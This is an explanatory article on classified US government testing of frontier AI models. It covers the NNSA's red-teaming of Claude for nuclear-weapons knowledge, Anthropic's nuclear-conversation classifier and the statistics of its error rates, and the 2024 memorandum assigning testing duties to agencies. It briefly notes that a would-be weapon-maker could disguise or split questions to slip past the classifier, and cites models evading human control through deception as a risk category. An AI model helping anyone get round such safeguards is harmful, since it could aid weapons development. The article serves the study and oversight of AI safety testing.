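# Classified US Government Testing of Frontier AI Models

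## How classified testing differs from ordinary testing, and which agencies do it

Classified testing of AI models uses secret information, secret computer systems or both, so only people with security clearances can do it. US government agencies use it to test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. The earliest known case began in April 2024, when nuclear specialists at the Department of Energy started testing Anthropic's model Claude. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed that no frontier model had run in a top secret environment before. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second programme, which measures models' abilities in cyber attack and defence.

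The need for secrecy is clearest in the nuclear case. Suppose a tester asks a model about a difficult step in designing a nuclear weapon and gets a detailed, confident answer. The model is dangerous if the answer is right, but much less so if it contains an error that would delay a bomb-maker by two years. The tester can only tell which it is by knowing the right answer, which is classified. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* says the company went to the government because the sensitivity of the information makes such risks hard to judge "for a private company acting alone".

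Most testing of AI models doesn't require secret knowledge. In red-teaming, experts try to draw harmful behaviour or information out of a model, and they can recognise most kinds of harm without classified information. Companies also run benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Either method counts as pre-deployment testing if it happens before the developer releases the model. Governments also do plenty of this ordinary, unclassified testing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British government teams found specific weaknesses in the company's defences, and did so more effectively when they had deeper access to its systems.

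### Secrets, clearances and closed networks

The Obama White House's *21st Century Government* reproduces the 2009 executive order that sets the general rules for classifying US government information. An authorised official chooses one of three levels according to the harm a leak could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and the information must fall into one of eight categories, including cryptology, weapons of mass destruction and the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security.

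Officials can also classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that it produced or had someone produce for it. They cannot classify a company's own model, or tests the company ran with its own staff and material, just because the contents look alarming. They can classify the questions a government laboratory wrote and what its testers found. They can even classify a collection of public items if together they reveal a connection that no single item does. A list of forty test questions could qualify even if each came from an open textbook, because the selection would reveal which steps weapons experts think are hard.

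To read classified information, a person needs a favourable eligibility decision (commonly called a security clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know that particular information. A clearance therefore doesn't give an AI company's engineer general access to weapons data.

Agencies must also keep unauthorised people out of every computer system that handles secrets, and for the most sensitive material they use networks cut off from the public internet. Typing a weapons secret into Claude or ChatGPT would leak it, because the text goes to servers that the company or its cloud supplier runs. If the test questions are secret, the company has to supply a copy of the model that runs inside the closed network. The company's uncleared staff then cannot read the conversations, and they learn how the model did only if the agency tells them.

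Information about nuclear weapons has its own legal category, Restricted Data, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The category excludes information the government has since declassified or removed from it. No official has to decide to classify Restricted Data. Under a NASA rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricted data*, it is classified "when originated or by operation of the law". The definition also doesn't depend on who owns the information, so on its plain wording, a new and correct piece of bomb design would be Restricted Data even if a commercial model wrote it for a private user.

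It is unclear whether a court would enforce the category that far. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. But they expect courts to see such a scheme as a prior restraint on speech, which the government can defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They also think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use models to write. A bomb recipe may be one of the few texts for which the government could show such a threat.

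Restricted Data is also harder to share with allies. An agency may pass ordinary classified information to a foreign government if the agency that produced it consents, but Restricted Data carries further legal limits on transmission to other countries. The Department of Energy's *Formerly Restricted Data* describes a class of information on the military use of atomic weapons that officials have removed from the Restricted Data category but that is still subject to these limits.

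### Secret questions, secret systems and secret results

Classified AI testing can involve secret questions, a secret computer system, or secret results, and each can occur without the others. News stories tend not to distinguish between them, perhaps because the nuclear tests of Claude seem to have involved all three.

An agency may install a model on a Top Secret network so that analysts can summarise documents with it, which involves no testing. The agency could also run a public benchmark there to check that the model works as well inside the network as outside.

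Classified knowledge can guide a test run on ordinary computers. When Anthropic built a filter to detect conversations about nuclear weapons, the government's nuclear specialists gave it a list of warning signs, written at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to read it, without sharing the weapons knowledge behind the list. Anthropic made up test conversations, ran the filter on them and published the score.

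Results can stay hidden even when nothing else about a test is secret. The Commerce Department's testing body leads what NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls "unclassified evaluations", but it has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. An agency head can release unpublished results at any time, whereas classified results must first be formally declassified, by default after ten years if the classifying official can't name an earlier date. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify anything to prevent embarrassment, hide inefficiency or restrain competition, but people without clearances have little means of checking whether officials comply.

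The reasons for secrecy also differ. In the nuclear case, the answers themselves are dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* gives a different reason for the cyber benchmark that the president ordered in 2026: adversaries who could study the test would learn which attacks the government can and cannot detect. The article also notes that developers without clearances might never find out how their own model did. The order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leaves this to the agencies, which are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Another reason to hide a test is that companies can train their models on leaked questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes the score much less meaningful. Avoiding this requires keeping the questions private,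 but it does not require clearances.

### Testing a model for danger and buying it for government work

The government also checks models that it wants to use itself. Three days after the June 2026 order on testing, Trump signed a separate memorandum on adopting AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order calls for a process to identify models with advanced cyber capabilities. The memorandum directs the security agencies to make the best frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals" and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, steerable and lawful in operation.

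A test for danger measures what an outsider could do with the model, while a buyer's test checks whether it does the job and follows instructions. Skill at finding holes in software can count against a model in the first, because it is a hazard in a product on general sale, and in its favour in the second, because a cyber agency would want it. So a model's presence on an agency's secret network is not evidence that the agency has tested it for danger. In November 2024, for example, Anthropic's nuclear-risk testing with the Energy Department was separate from its deal with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to defence and intelligence agencies.

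The National Security Agency now helps test AI models and also wants to use them in its own analysis. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the agency had a key role in the new voluntary testing programme, though its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. Two weeks later, in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the agency's cybersecurity chief looked forward to AI doing "much faster" what takes analysts days or weeks. There is nothing improper in doing both, but when the agency asks for access to a model, an outsider cannot assume which purpose it has in mind.

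### The agencies

The **National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA)** maintains the American nuclear stockpile. It is a semi-autonomous part of the Energy Department, as Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) notes, and its head answers to the Secretary of Energy. The NNSA and the department's national laboratories know how the weapons work, so the NNSA is the one American tester that can judge whether an answer about a bomb is correct.

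The **National Security Agency (NSA)** is the defence department's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. It has special knowledge of real intrusions, including which methods work, against whom, and what foreign services are doing. Under the 2026 order, its director acts for the Secretary of War, the Trump administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, and decides whether a model's cyber capability crosses a secret threshold.

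The **Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** is the Commerce Department's testing body. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and in 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. This section uses the name CAISI because most of the agreements and tests discussed here date from that period. CAISI has far less secret information than NNSA or the NSA, but it is AI companies' main point of contact in the government and makes voluntary agreements with them. Its staff specialise in evaluating models, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

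CAISI's chain of command is less clear than its organisation chart suggests. It is formally part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The administration hired a director in April 2026 who lasted only days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would stand in. Lutnick had also invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By October the White House planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to work under Kratsios and Cairncross.

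Cairncross runs the **Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD)**, and in the 2026 order he acts for the White House Chief of Staff. ONCD is a policy office with no laboratory, but it deals with all the agencies above and can see where their views of a model conflict. It is not the only coordinator, since in October 2026 Trump made the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, his "AI czar" as well.

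The **AI Security Institute (UK AISI)** answers to British ministers and tests frontier models by voluntary agreement with their developers. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of such tests, before and after release, in areas including cyber security, chemistry and models' ability to act on their own. The institute works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists, so it is used to handling secret information. It also publishes a good deal, and few governments have as much experience comparing different companies' models.

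UK AISI has roughly eight times CAISI's budget of $10 million a year, so money does not explain any advantage that Washington has over London in testing. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, which makes the US government their home government. It can bring their models into its own closed networks and test them with questions that US law restricts it from showing to anyone abroad. It also has legal powers over the companies. Each arrangement since 2024 raises the questions of what the home government can see through it and why other governments cannot see the same. The reason could be that the law forbids it, that Washington prefers it that way, or that the companies have not offered.

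## The nuclear tests of Claude in a Top Secret cloud, 2024 to 2025

The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, the mid-sized model in Anthropic's Claude 3 family, in April 2024. Anthropic had released the model in March, so the work did not count as pre-deployment testing. The NNSA wanted to find out whether people could misuse Claude to develop nuclear weapons and whether its answers could pose radiological risks. Anthropic disclosed the tests that November, when Axios reported that a pilot programme would run until February 2025 and would also cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model released in June. The work had been under way for six months when President Biden signed the National Security Memorandum, which required the Energy Department to run classified tests of this kind. The work continued after the pilot ended. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that NNSA staff had spent a year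 red-teaming its models and that the two organisations were still working together on evaluations.

Anthropic could not grade Claude's answers itself. Its staff could have quizzed Claude on textbooks and declassified reports, but that would only have measured its knowledge of public information. Hiring retired weapons designers would not have helped much either, because they remain bound by secrecy. Telling an uncleared colleague that an answer is right, or which step in it is wrong, would itself reveal classified information.

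Anthropic can do far more by itself in biology than in nuclear weapons design. For the system card (a published safety report) of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, it asked people with biology doctorates to work out catastrophic scenarios, then had the plans assessed for feasibility. No participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings, though experts in the field consistently could. Anthropic published that result and its reasons for thinking the model fell short of a world-leading expert. Enough biologists work outside government, on open literature, for a company to recruit both the participants and the judges, whereas nearly everyone who could judge a plan for a nuclear weapon works for a government or used to.

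### What went into the closed system and what came out

Anthropic prepared Claude for the government through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, and Axios described the environment where it ran as top secret. Amazon's data centres for Top Secret work are cut off from the public internet, so NNSA staff could ask Claude about real weapons problems there without the questions reaching Anthropic.

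Such an arrangement doesn't require Anthropic to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Cloud customers normally send questions to a model and receive answers without having its weights. Whether the NNSA had deeper access is not public.

Almost nothing is public about the red-teaming itself, including how many experts took part, how many questions they asked, how they scored the answers and which version of Claude they used. The version matters because a refusal from the ordinary Claude shows only that its safeguards held against that wording. Even a year of refusals would reveal little about what the model knows, and a cleverer request might still extract it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains that the company's own tests of dangerous abilities include "helpful-only" versions, from which it has removed the safeguards.

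The findings are not public either. Anthropic did not disclose them in 2024 because the testing was so sensitive, but it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Claude ever gave the testers a correct answer to a secret question. The later safeguards don't show whether it did, because weapons experts could list the warning signs of a dangerous conversation even if Claude had never taken part in one.

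The main known result of the tests is a shareable list of risk indicators, which the NNSA drew from its red-teaming. The indicators help distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA also gave Anthropic example prompts and, later, its assessment of how well the company's filter had labelled a set of test conversations.

Anthropic gave the NNSA the model and then the filter's scores on those test conversations. It did not want to give the government its users' real conversations, and the NNSA did not want to give Anthropic weapons information. According to Anthropic, working around these two restrictions was harder than any of the technical work. The two sides did so by exchanging invented conversations that contained no user data or weapons information.

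It is unclear whether any Restricted Data entered the system. Even a Top Secret system needs specific approval to process it. On 30 June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced another cloud built with Amazon, which it called the first to receive "enterprise authorization" for Secret Restricted Data, meaning approval for use across the organisation. The tests of Claude may have had a narrower approval for a single project, or the testers may have kept Restricted Data out of their questions and checked the answers from memory. This second approach would have limited what they could ask. It would also have failed to keep Restricted Data out of the system if Claude had produced a correct piece of bomb design, which would arguably itself be Restricted Data.

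The NNSA therefore knows things about Claude that Anthropic may not fully know. Other governments know only what Anthropic has chosen to publish. Britain designs its own warheads, so its scientists could judge many of the same answers, but they would need a copy of Claude on a closed British system to ask their own classified questions.

### The classifier of August 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations with Claude as concerning or benign in real time. The company's Policy and Safeguards teams built it from the NNSA's indicators, with help from the Energy Department's national laboratories.

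To test the classifier, Anthropic took the NNSA's example prompts and generated many more like them, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Each prompt had an expected label. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores agreed with the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on the agency's comments and repeated the test. Without the NNSA's check, Anthropic would have had to judge the classifier by its own guesses about what worries a weapons expert.

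The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which headlines rounded to "96% accuracy". Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first reported that the classifier had mislabelled harmless conversations as harmful. Axios later corrected the story to say that it had labelled 5.2% of the harmful ones as harmless.

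Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were harmless, but its percentages imply that about 27% were. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed were also the 3.8% of all prompts that it labeled wrongly. The harmful share was therefore 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. If these figures come from the set of just over 300 prompts, roughly 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed about a dozen.

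The score may somewhat overstate how well the classifier works. Anthropic went through several rounds of testing and adjustment, and it hasn't said whether the final figures come from prompts that were new to the classifier. Axios wrote that the company used the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the same prompts were used for both, the classifier could have done well partly by fitting their quirks. The prompts also came from the same expert guidance as the classifier. A high score therefore shows that Anthropic turned the guidance into working software, but not whether the NNSA left a dangerous line of questioning off its list, perhaps because the topic was too secret to include.

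### What 80 harmless prompts can show

Anthropic took the absence of false alarms to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but about 80 prompts is a small sample for such a broad conclusion.

A clean score on 80 harmless nuclear conversations shows, with the usual 95% confidence, that the classifier's false-alarm rate is below about 3.7%. A classifier that wrongly flags a fraction *f* of such conversations has a (1 − *f*)⁸⁰ chance of flagging none of the 80. That chance is 45% if *f* is 1%, and it falls to 5% when *f* reaches about 3.7%.

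A rate of that size would be harmless in a test where most of the prompts are dangerous. It would matter much more in real use. Imagine a million conversations that touch on nuclear subjects, with 100 harmful ones among them, or one in 10,000. (Anthropic has published no such figure, only that nuclear conversations are rare, so these numbers are for illustration.) The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. The number of innocent conversations it flagged alongside them would depend entirely on *f*:

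| False-alarm rate | Chance of no false alarms in 80 harmless prompts | False alarms in the million conversations | Share of flagged conversations that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 5% | 37,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 45% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 100 | 49% |

The test results barely distinguish between these rows, but the difference matters to whoever reviews the flags. In the top row, a reviewer would read nearly 400 innocent conversations for each harmful one, while in the bottom row about half the flags would be real. Anthropic would have needed to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that the false-alarm rate was as low as 0.01%. An AI company can easily generate that many prompts, but having the NNSA's experts confirm the labels would be much harder, which may be why the test was so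 small.

Overall accuracy is even less informative in these conditions. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the hypothetical million conversations, because it would be wrong only about the 100 harmful ones.

The test gives a better estimate of the miss rate, because it contained more harmful prompts. A dozen misses among about 220 is consistent with a true miss rate of about 3% to 9%, but only for requests that resemble the test prompts. Someone trying to design a weapon would have good reason to disguise the subject or split it into routine engineering questions. They might also need to ask many questions, which would give the classifier more chances to catch them, but a disguise that worked once would probably work again.

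### On real conversations

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It soon raised false alarms. News from the Middle East had led users to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations even though nobody in them was seeking help with a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that its synthetic prompts had been clearly harmful or clearly harmless, while real users' conversations were "more complex and surprising".

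To deal with these errors, the company used a second step, called hierarchical summarisation, to review many flagged conversations as a group. Viewed together, they were obviously about current events. A second filter like this can make up for a fairly poor first one. Suppose the false-alarm rate in the example above is 1%, and the second step clears 99 of every 100 innocent conversations while keeping all the harmful ones. The 10,000 false alarms then shrink to 100, and about half of the remaining flags are correct. Anthropic has not published a score for its second step, so the combined system can't be compared with this example.

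As evidence that the classifier catches real threats, Anthropic reported that it had flagged deliberately alarming prompts from some of the company's own red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was on. This was a fairer test than the synthetic one because the red-teamers had not written their prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts they tried or how many the classifier missed. It also did not report catching any outside user seeking help with a weapon. There may have been no such users, the classifier may have missed them, or the company may prefer not to discuss them.

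### Whether nuclear knowledge is the danger

A more basic doubt about the tests is whether a chatbot's knowledge makes much difference to who gets a bomb. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own industry body, held a series of workshops with nuclear security specialists in 2025, together with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Its *Research Update* (2026) concluded that the main obstacle for would-be attackers is getting good enough nuclear material, and that a lack of dangerous knowledge holds them back much less. Governments apply their strictest protection to stocks of two kilograms or more of plutonium, or five kilograms or more of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, and an AI model cannot supply either. The forum suggested that concentrating on testing and strengthening the defences of nuclear sites may make more sense than concentrating on testing AI models.

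CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*, an essay on a Princeton University technology policy blog, describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. He had no fissile material, so nobody found out whether the design would have worked. His example suggests that a chatbot that does the same adds less than it first appears to. But the government classified his paper and made it illegal to distribute, so officials evidently thought that combining public facts in the right way could produce something worth keeping secret. AI models are also good at combining scattered facts.

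The forum's conclusion is also of limited use for judging the NNSA's work. The specialists said at the start that it was hard to make progress on the risks from AI without deep nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The workshops avoided this problem by examining the theft of material and the sabotage of civilian facilities instead of weapons design. They therefore could not determine whether Claude has useful information about bomb design, which the NNSA's red-teaming was meant to find out.

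The NNSA and Anthropic gave their reasons for the testing when they announced it in 2024. Wendin Smith, who led the NNSA's work on counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios there was "a national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce outputs that posed nuclear or radiological risks. Marina Favaro, then Anthropic's national security policy lead, said the government had expertise needed to evaluate certain risks and that the work would help developers build stronger safeguards. Neither claimed that Claude had given useful help to a bomb-maker.

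If nuclear material is the main obstacle, the tests matter most for the few who can obtain it. A government with a secret enrichment programme might have the uranium but lack experience in turning it into a working weapon. Reliable advice on a hard step could save it months or years, but would be almost worthless to an isolated terrorist with no material. The possibility of helping such a government seems a good enough reason to test models, since a few specialists and a secure copy of Claude cost very little compared with a nuclear weapons programme. But the case for testing rests on how bad the outcome would be, and the public evidence doesn't show whether Claude could provide that help.

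The forum's specialists also described dangers that a filter for conversations about weapons could easily miss. A model could find a plant's weak points by combining public information about its layout, suppliers and routines. It could also help plan an attack or write convincing messages to deceive the staff. Much of this would look like ordinary research into a company or a building. The NNSA's indicators are secret and may cover some of these dangers, but Anthropic describes the classifier as a tool for spotting conversations about developing nuclear weapons.

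### Other developers, and what happened in 2026

Anthropic hoped that its rivals would copy the method. It promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The software may well be easy to copy, but a company would also need the indicators and someone qualified to check its labels, and it would depend on the NNSA's willingness to help with both.

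There is little public sign that other companies have adopted Anthropic's classifier. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum linked to it as an example of a possible safeguard, but named no other company that used one. The Forum listed developing shared methods for testing nuclear risks without classified information as future work. It is also unclear whether the NNSA has put any other company's models through a comparable year of red-teaming.

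A classifier like Anthropic's can only screen conversations that pass through a company's own servers, so it offers no protection once people can download a model and run it themselves. The forum also mentioned removing sensitive information from a model's training data, but said that how well this works is an open research question.

It is not clear whether the testing of Claude continued through 2026. On 27 February, during a dispute over the defence department's terms for using the model, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. He gave agencies six months to phase it out. A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology, according to Salem (2026), *Trump, Anthropic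 feud has potential implications for NNSA*. The outcome of that review is not public. The department could have exempted tests for danger, but the testers would still have needed a current copy of Claude and an agreement with the company that supplied it.

Anthropic's reports changed at about the same time. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one risk category, with a separate entry for radiological and nuclear risks. In the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, the first under a revised safety policy, the two weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may have come to see nuclear knowledge as the smaller risk, or it may have left the question to the government experts who alone could answer it.

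## The October 2024 memorandum and the TRAINS Taskforce

One agency and one company arranged the nuclear tests of Claude. On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum that made such testing a standing duty of several agencies, assigning unclassified tests to some and classified tests to others. The government already had a right to information about companies' own safety tests, and two companies had recently agreed to let it run tests of its own.

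### Reporting and access before the memorandum

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on 30 October 2023. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", roughly general-purpose models that do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety (Federal Register, 2023). The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. Models with added safeguards still met the definition.

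The order required developers to report to the government on their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their own red-teaming. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Until officials set other criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

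This gave the government a company's test results but no access to the model. A company that had never tested its model on uranium enrichment had nothing to report on it. Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over events and self-replication, but this interim list did not include nuclear weapons.

Biden gave the nuclear question to the Energy Department instead. His order told the department to plan and build tools for judging whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and certain other threats, and to use them only to guard against those threats. This came some months before the department's specialists began testing Claude. The order did not explain how the department would obtain the models.

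Voluntary agreements partly solved that problem. On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute, which later became CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that neither agreement was legally binding.

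A week earlier, officials had finished signing an agreement between the Energy and Commerce departments. The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) gave Commerce the job of negotiating with AI companies for access on behalf of both departments. Energy would lead all nuclear and radiological evaluations, classified or not, and would also test for chemical and biological dangers. It would share classified conclusions with Commerce staff who had clearances and a need to know. Officials had thus settled much of the division of labour in Biden's memorandum two months before it appeared. This agreement was not binding either, and it transferred no money. The departments intended to announce it within 30 days but did not do so until 30 October, six days after Biden signed his memorandum.

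### Who tests for which danger

In section 3.3 of the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) made the US AI Safety Institute the government's primary point of contact for private developers and told it to lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release. The testing was to cover cyber security, biosecurity, chemical weapons and models' ability to act on their own. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a senior official called the memorandum "a formal charter" for the institute. A charter was useful because Commerce had set up the institute on the president's instructions, without an act of Congress.

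Biden gave the Energy Department the lead on both classified and unclassified testing for nuclear risk, which was outside the institute's remit. For cyber risk, he assigned unclassified testing to the institute and classified testing to the NSA, whose AI Security Center would test how much a model could speed up offensive operations.

| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
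| Cyber attack | The institute | NSA |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Energy Department |
| Chemical and biological | The institute | A roadmap and a pilot project |
| Models acting on their own | The institute | No agency named |

The gap in the last row may be deliberate. The government has classified knowledge of warheads and foreign hackers' methods, but in 2024 it probably had little about how an AI model might escape human control, so classified tests of that risk would have added less.

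Biden was most specific about the nuclear tests. He told the Energy Department, acting mainly through the NNSA, to seek to build facilities that could run tests with Restricted Data. The department also needed regularly updated automated tests and an interface for human red-teamers. Finally, it had to work out the technical and legal means of moving models into these facilities quickly, including companies' private models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The NNSA had done much of this once, for Claude, with help from Anthropic's existing cloud partner, but now it had to be ready for any developer's model.

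The department was also to test models unmodified and, where appropriate, after changes that could improve their performance, such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen material). Testing modified models addresses the problem of refusals that hide what a model knows, but it requires the developer to either fine-tune the model for the testers or let them do it.

Every agency that ran or funded safety tests had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, as far as the rules on classified information allowed. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would pass the finding to the developer, along with any advice on reducing the risk. Companies could thus deal with one office instead of five. But the institute might have to warn a developer when neither the developer's staff nor most of the institute's own could read the evidence.

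None of this required companies to take part. The institute only had to "pursue" tests of at least two models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests were to cover cyber attacks, biological or chemical weapons, malicious behaviour without human direction, and the ability to build other models with the same dangerous skills.

The memorandum's classified annex may contain further testing duties. It covers "additional sensitive national security issues", including ways to counter adversaries' use of AI. The annex evidently assigned tasks to agencies, because Biden told them to report on what they had done about those tasks. It is not public whether any of the tasks involved testing American models.

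### Chemical and biological weapons

For chemical and biological weapons, Biden asked for a plan before any regular classified testing. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute were to consult the Defense Department and write a roadmap of which classified evaluations to run, at what scale and in what order. Homeland Security would supply information about threats and help interpret the results. The Energy Department would set up a pilot project with the necessary experts and facilities.

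The roadmap also had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the evaluations for "offensive capability development". This is less of a problem for nuclear evaluations, because the United States openly maintains nuclear weapons and employs people to design them, but it has renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty. If a secret government project asked an AI model to plan the release of a pathogen and then had experts grade the plan, another country could see it as weapons research, and the secrecy would make it hard for the United States to prove otherwise.

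The benefit of classified tests is less obvious here, since companies can recruit qualified biologists themselves. The government's advantage is presumably its knowledge of real attackers, such as which methods they have tried and what went wrong. A model that helps with the exact step where an earlier group failed would be more worrying than its score on general biology questions suggests. The Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) named classified chemical and biological evaluations as a key focus of the two departments' work, but described them as still to be developed.

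### One model's route through the agencies

Six weeks before releasing a model, a company might call the institute to ask the government to test it first. They would agree on which version the institute will test and for how long. Under the agreement between Commerce and Energy, the institute can also ask for a copy on the Energy Department's behalf. The NSA isn't a party to that agreement, so its access would need a separate discussion, which the institute would help coordinate.

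The institute's part would probably resemble its test of OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. The US and UK institutes had access to a version of o1 for a limited period before release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The US institute gave it 40 hacking challenges from public competitions, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 100 messages per attempt. The model solved 45% of the challenges at least once, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. Specialists from the NSA and from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, then read the transcripts and gave their opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the model's strengths might mean for real operations. These reviewers could draw on classified experience to judge the unclassified test, though they couldn't include classified information in the report.

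Meanwhile, suppose the company takes three weeks to prepare a copy for the Energy Department's closed system. The memorandum gave the department 30 days to complete its first such evaluation, counting from the day the NNSA received a model at the right level of classification. The company releases the model on day 42. If the department works at the same pace here, it finishes on day 51 and then has another 30 days to share its results, so the institute might not hear of a nuclear problem until day 81. The public would have had the model for 39 days by then, even though everyone had met the deadlines. In an emergency the testers would surely report the problem sooner, but nothing in the public text required the company to wait for them.

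If the testers found that the model could correct a serious error in a weapon design, the details would be Restricted Data. A few people at the institute might have the clearance to read them, and they would have to work out what they could tell the company's uncleared engineers. They might say that the model needs a filter for a certain type of conversation and pass on warning signs like the ones the NNSA wrote for Anthropic. The company could then build the filter, ask for more evidence or carry on as before, because the memorandum gave no official the power to stop a release.

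The Energy Department would also report the finding to the president in a yearly assessment. Biden asked the department to recommend any corrective action in these assessments, including steps to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. His officials had evidently considered that a model might reveal nuclear secrets. The government might have been able to use the Act to pressure an unwilling company, if the courts had allowed it.

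With the company's consent, UK AISI could have tested the same model alongside the American institute, as it did with o1. It could then have compared its own results with the institute's. It would not have taken part in the Energy Department's or the NSA's tests unless those agencies chose to involve it.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

On 20 November 2024 the institute announced a group to bring the agencies together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* introduced it as the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with the institute in the chair. The first members came from four departments besides Commerce:

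- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military's use of AI
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health, from the Department of Health and Human Services.

The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) named the laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design and engineer the country's nuclear weapons. The other seven brought experience in areas such as reactors, nuclear materials, biology and large-scale computing.

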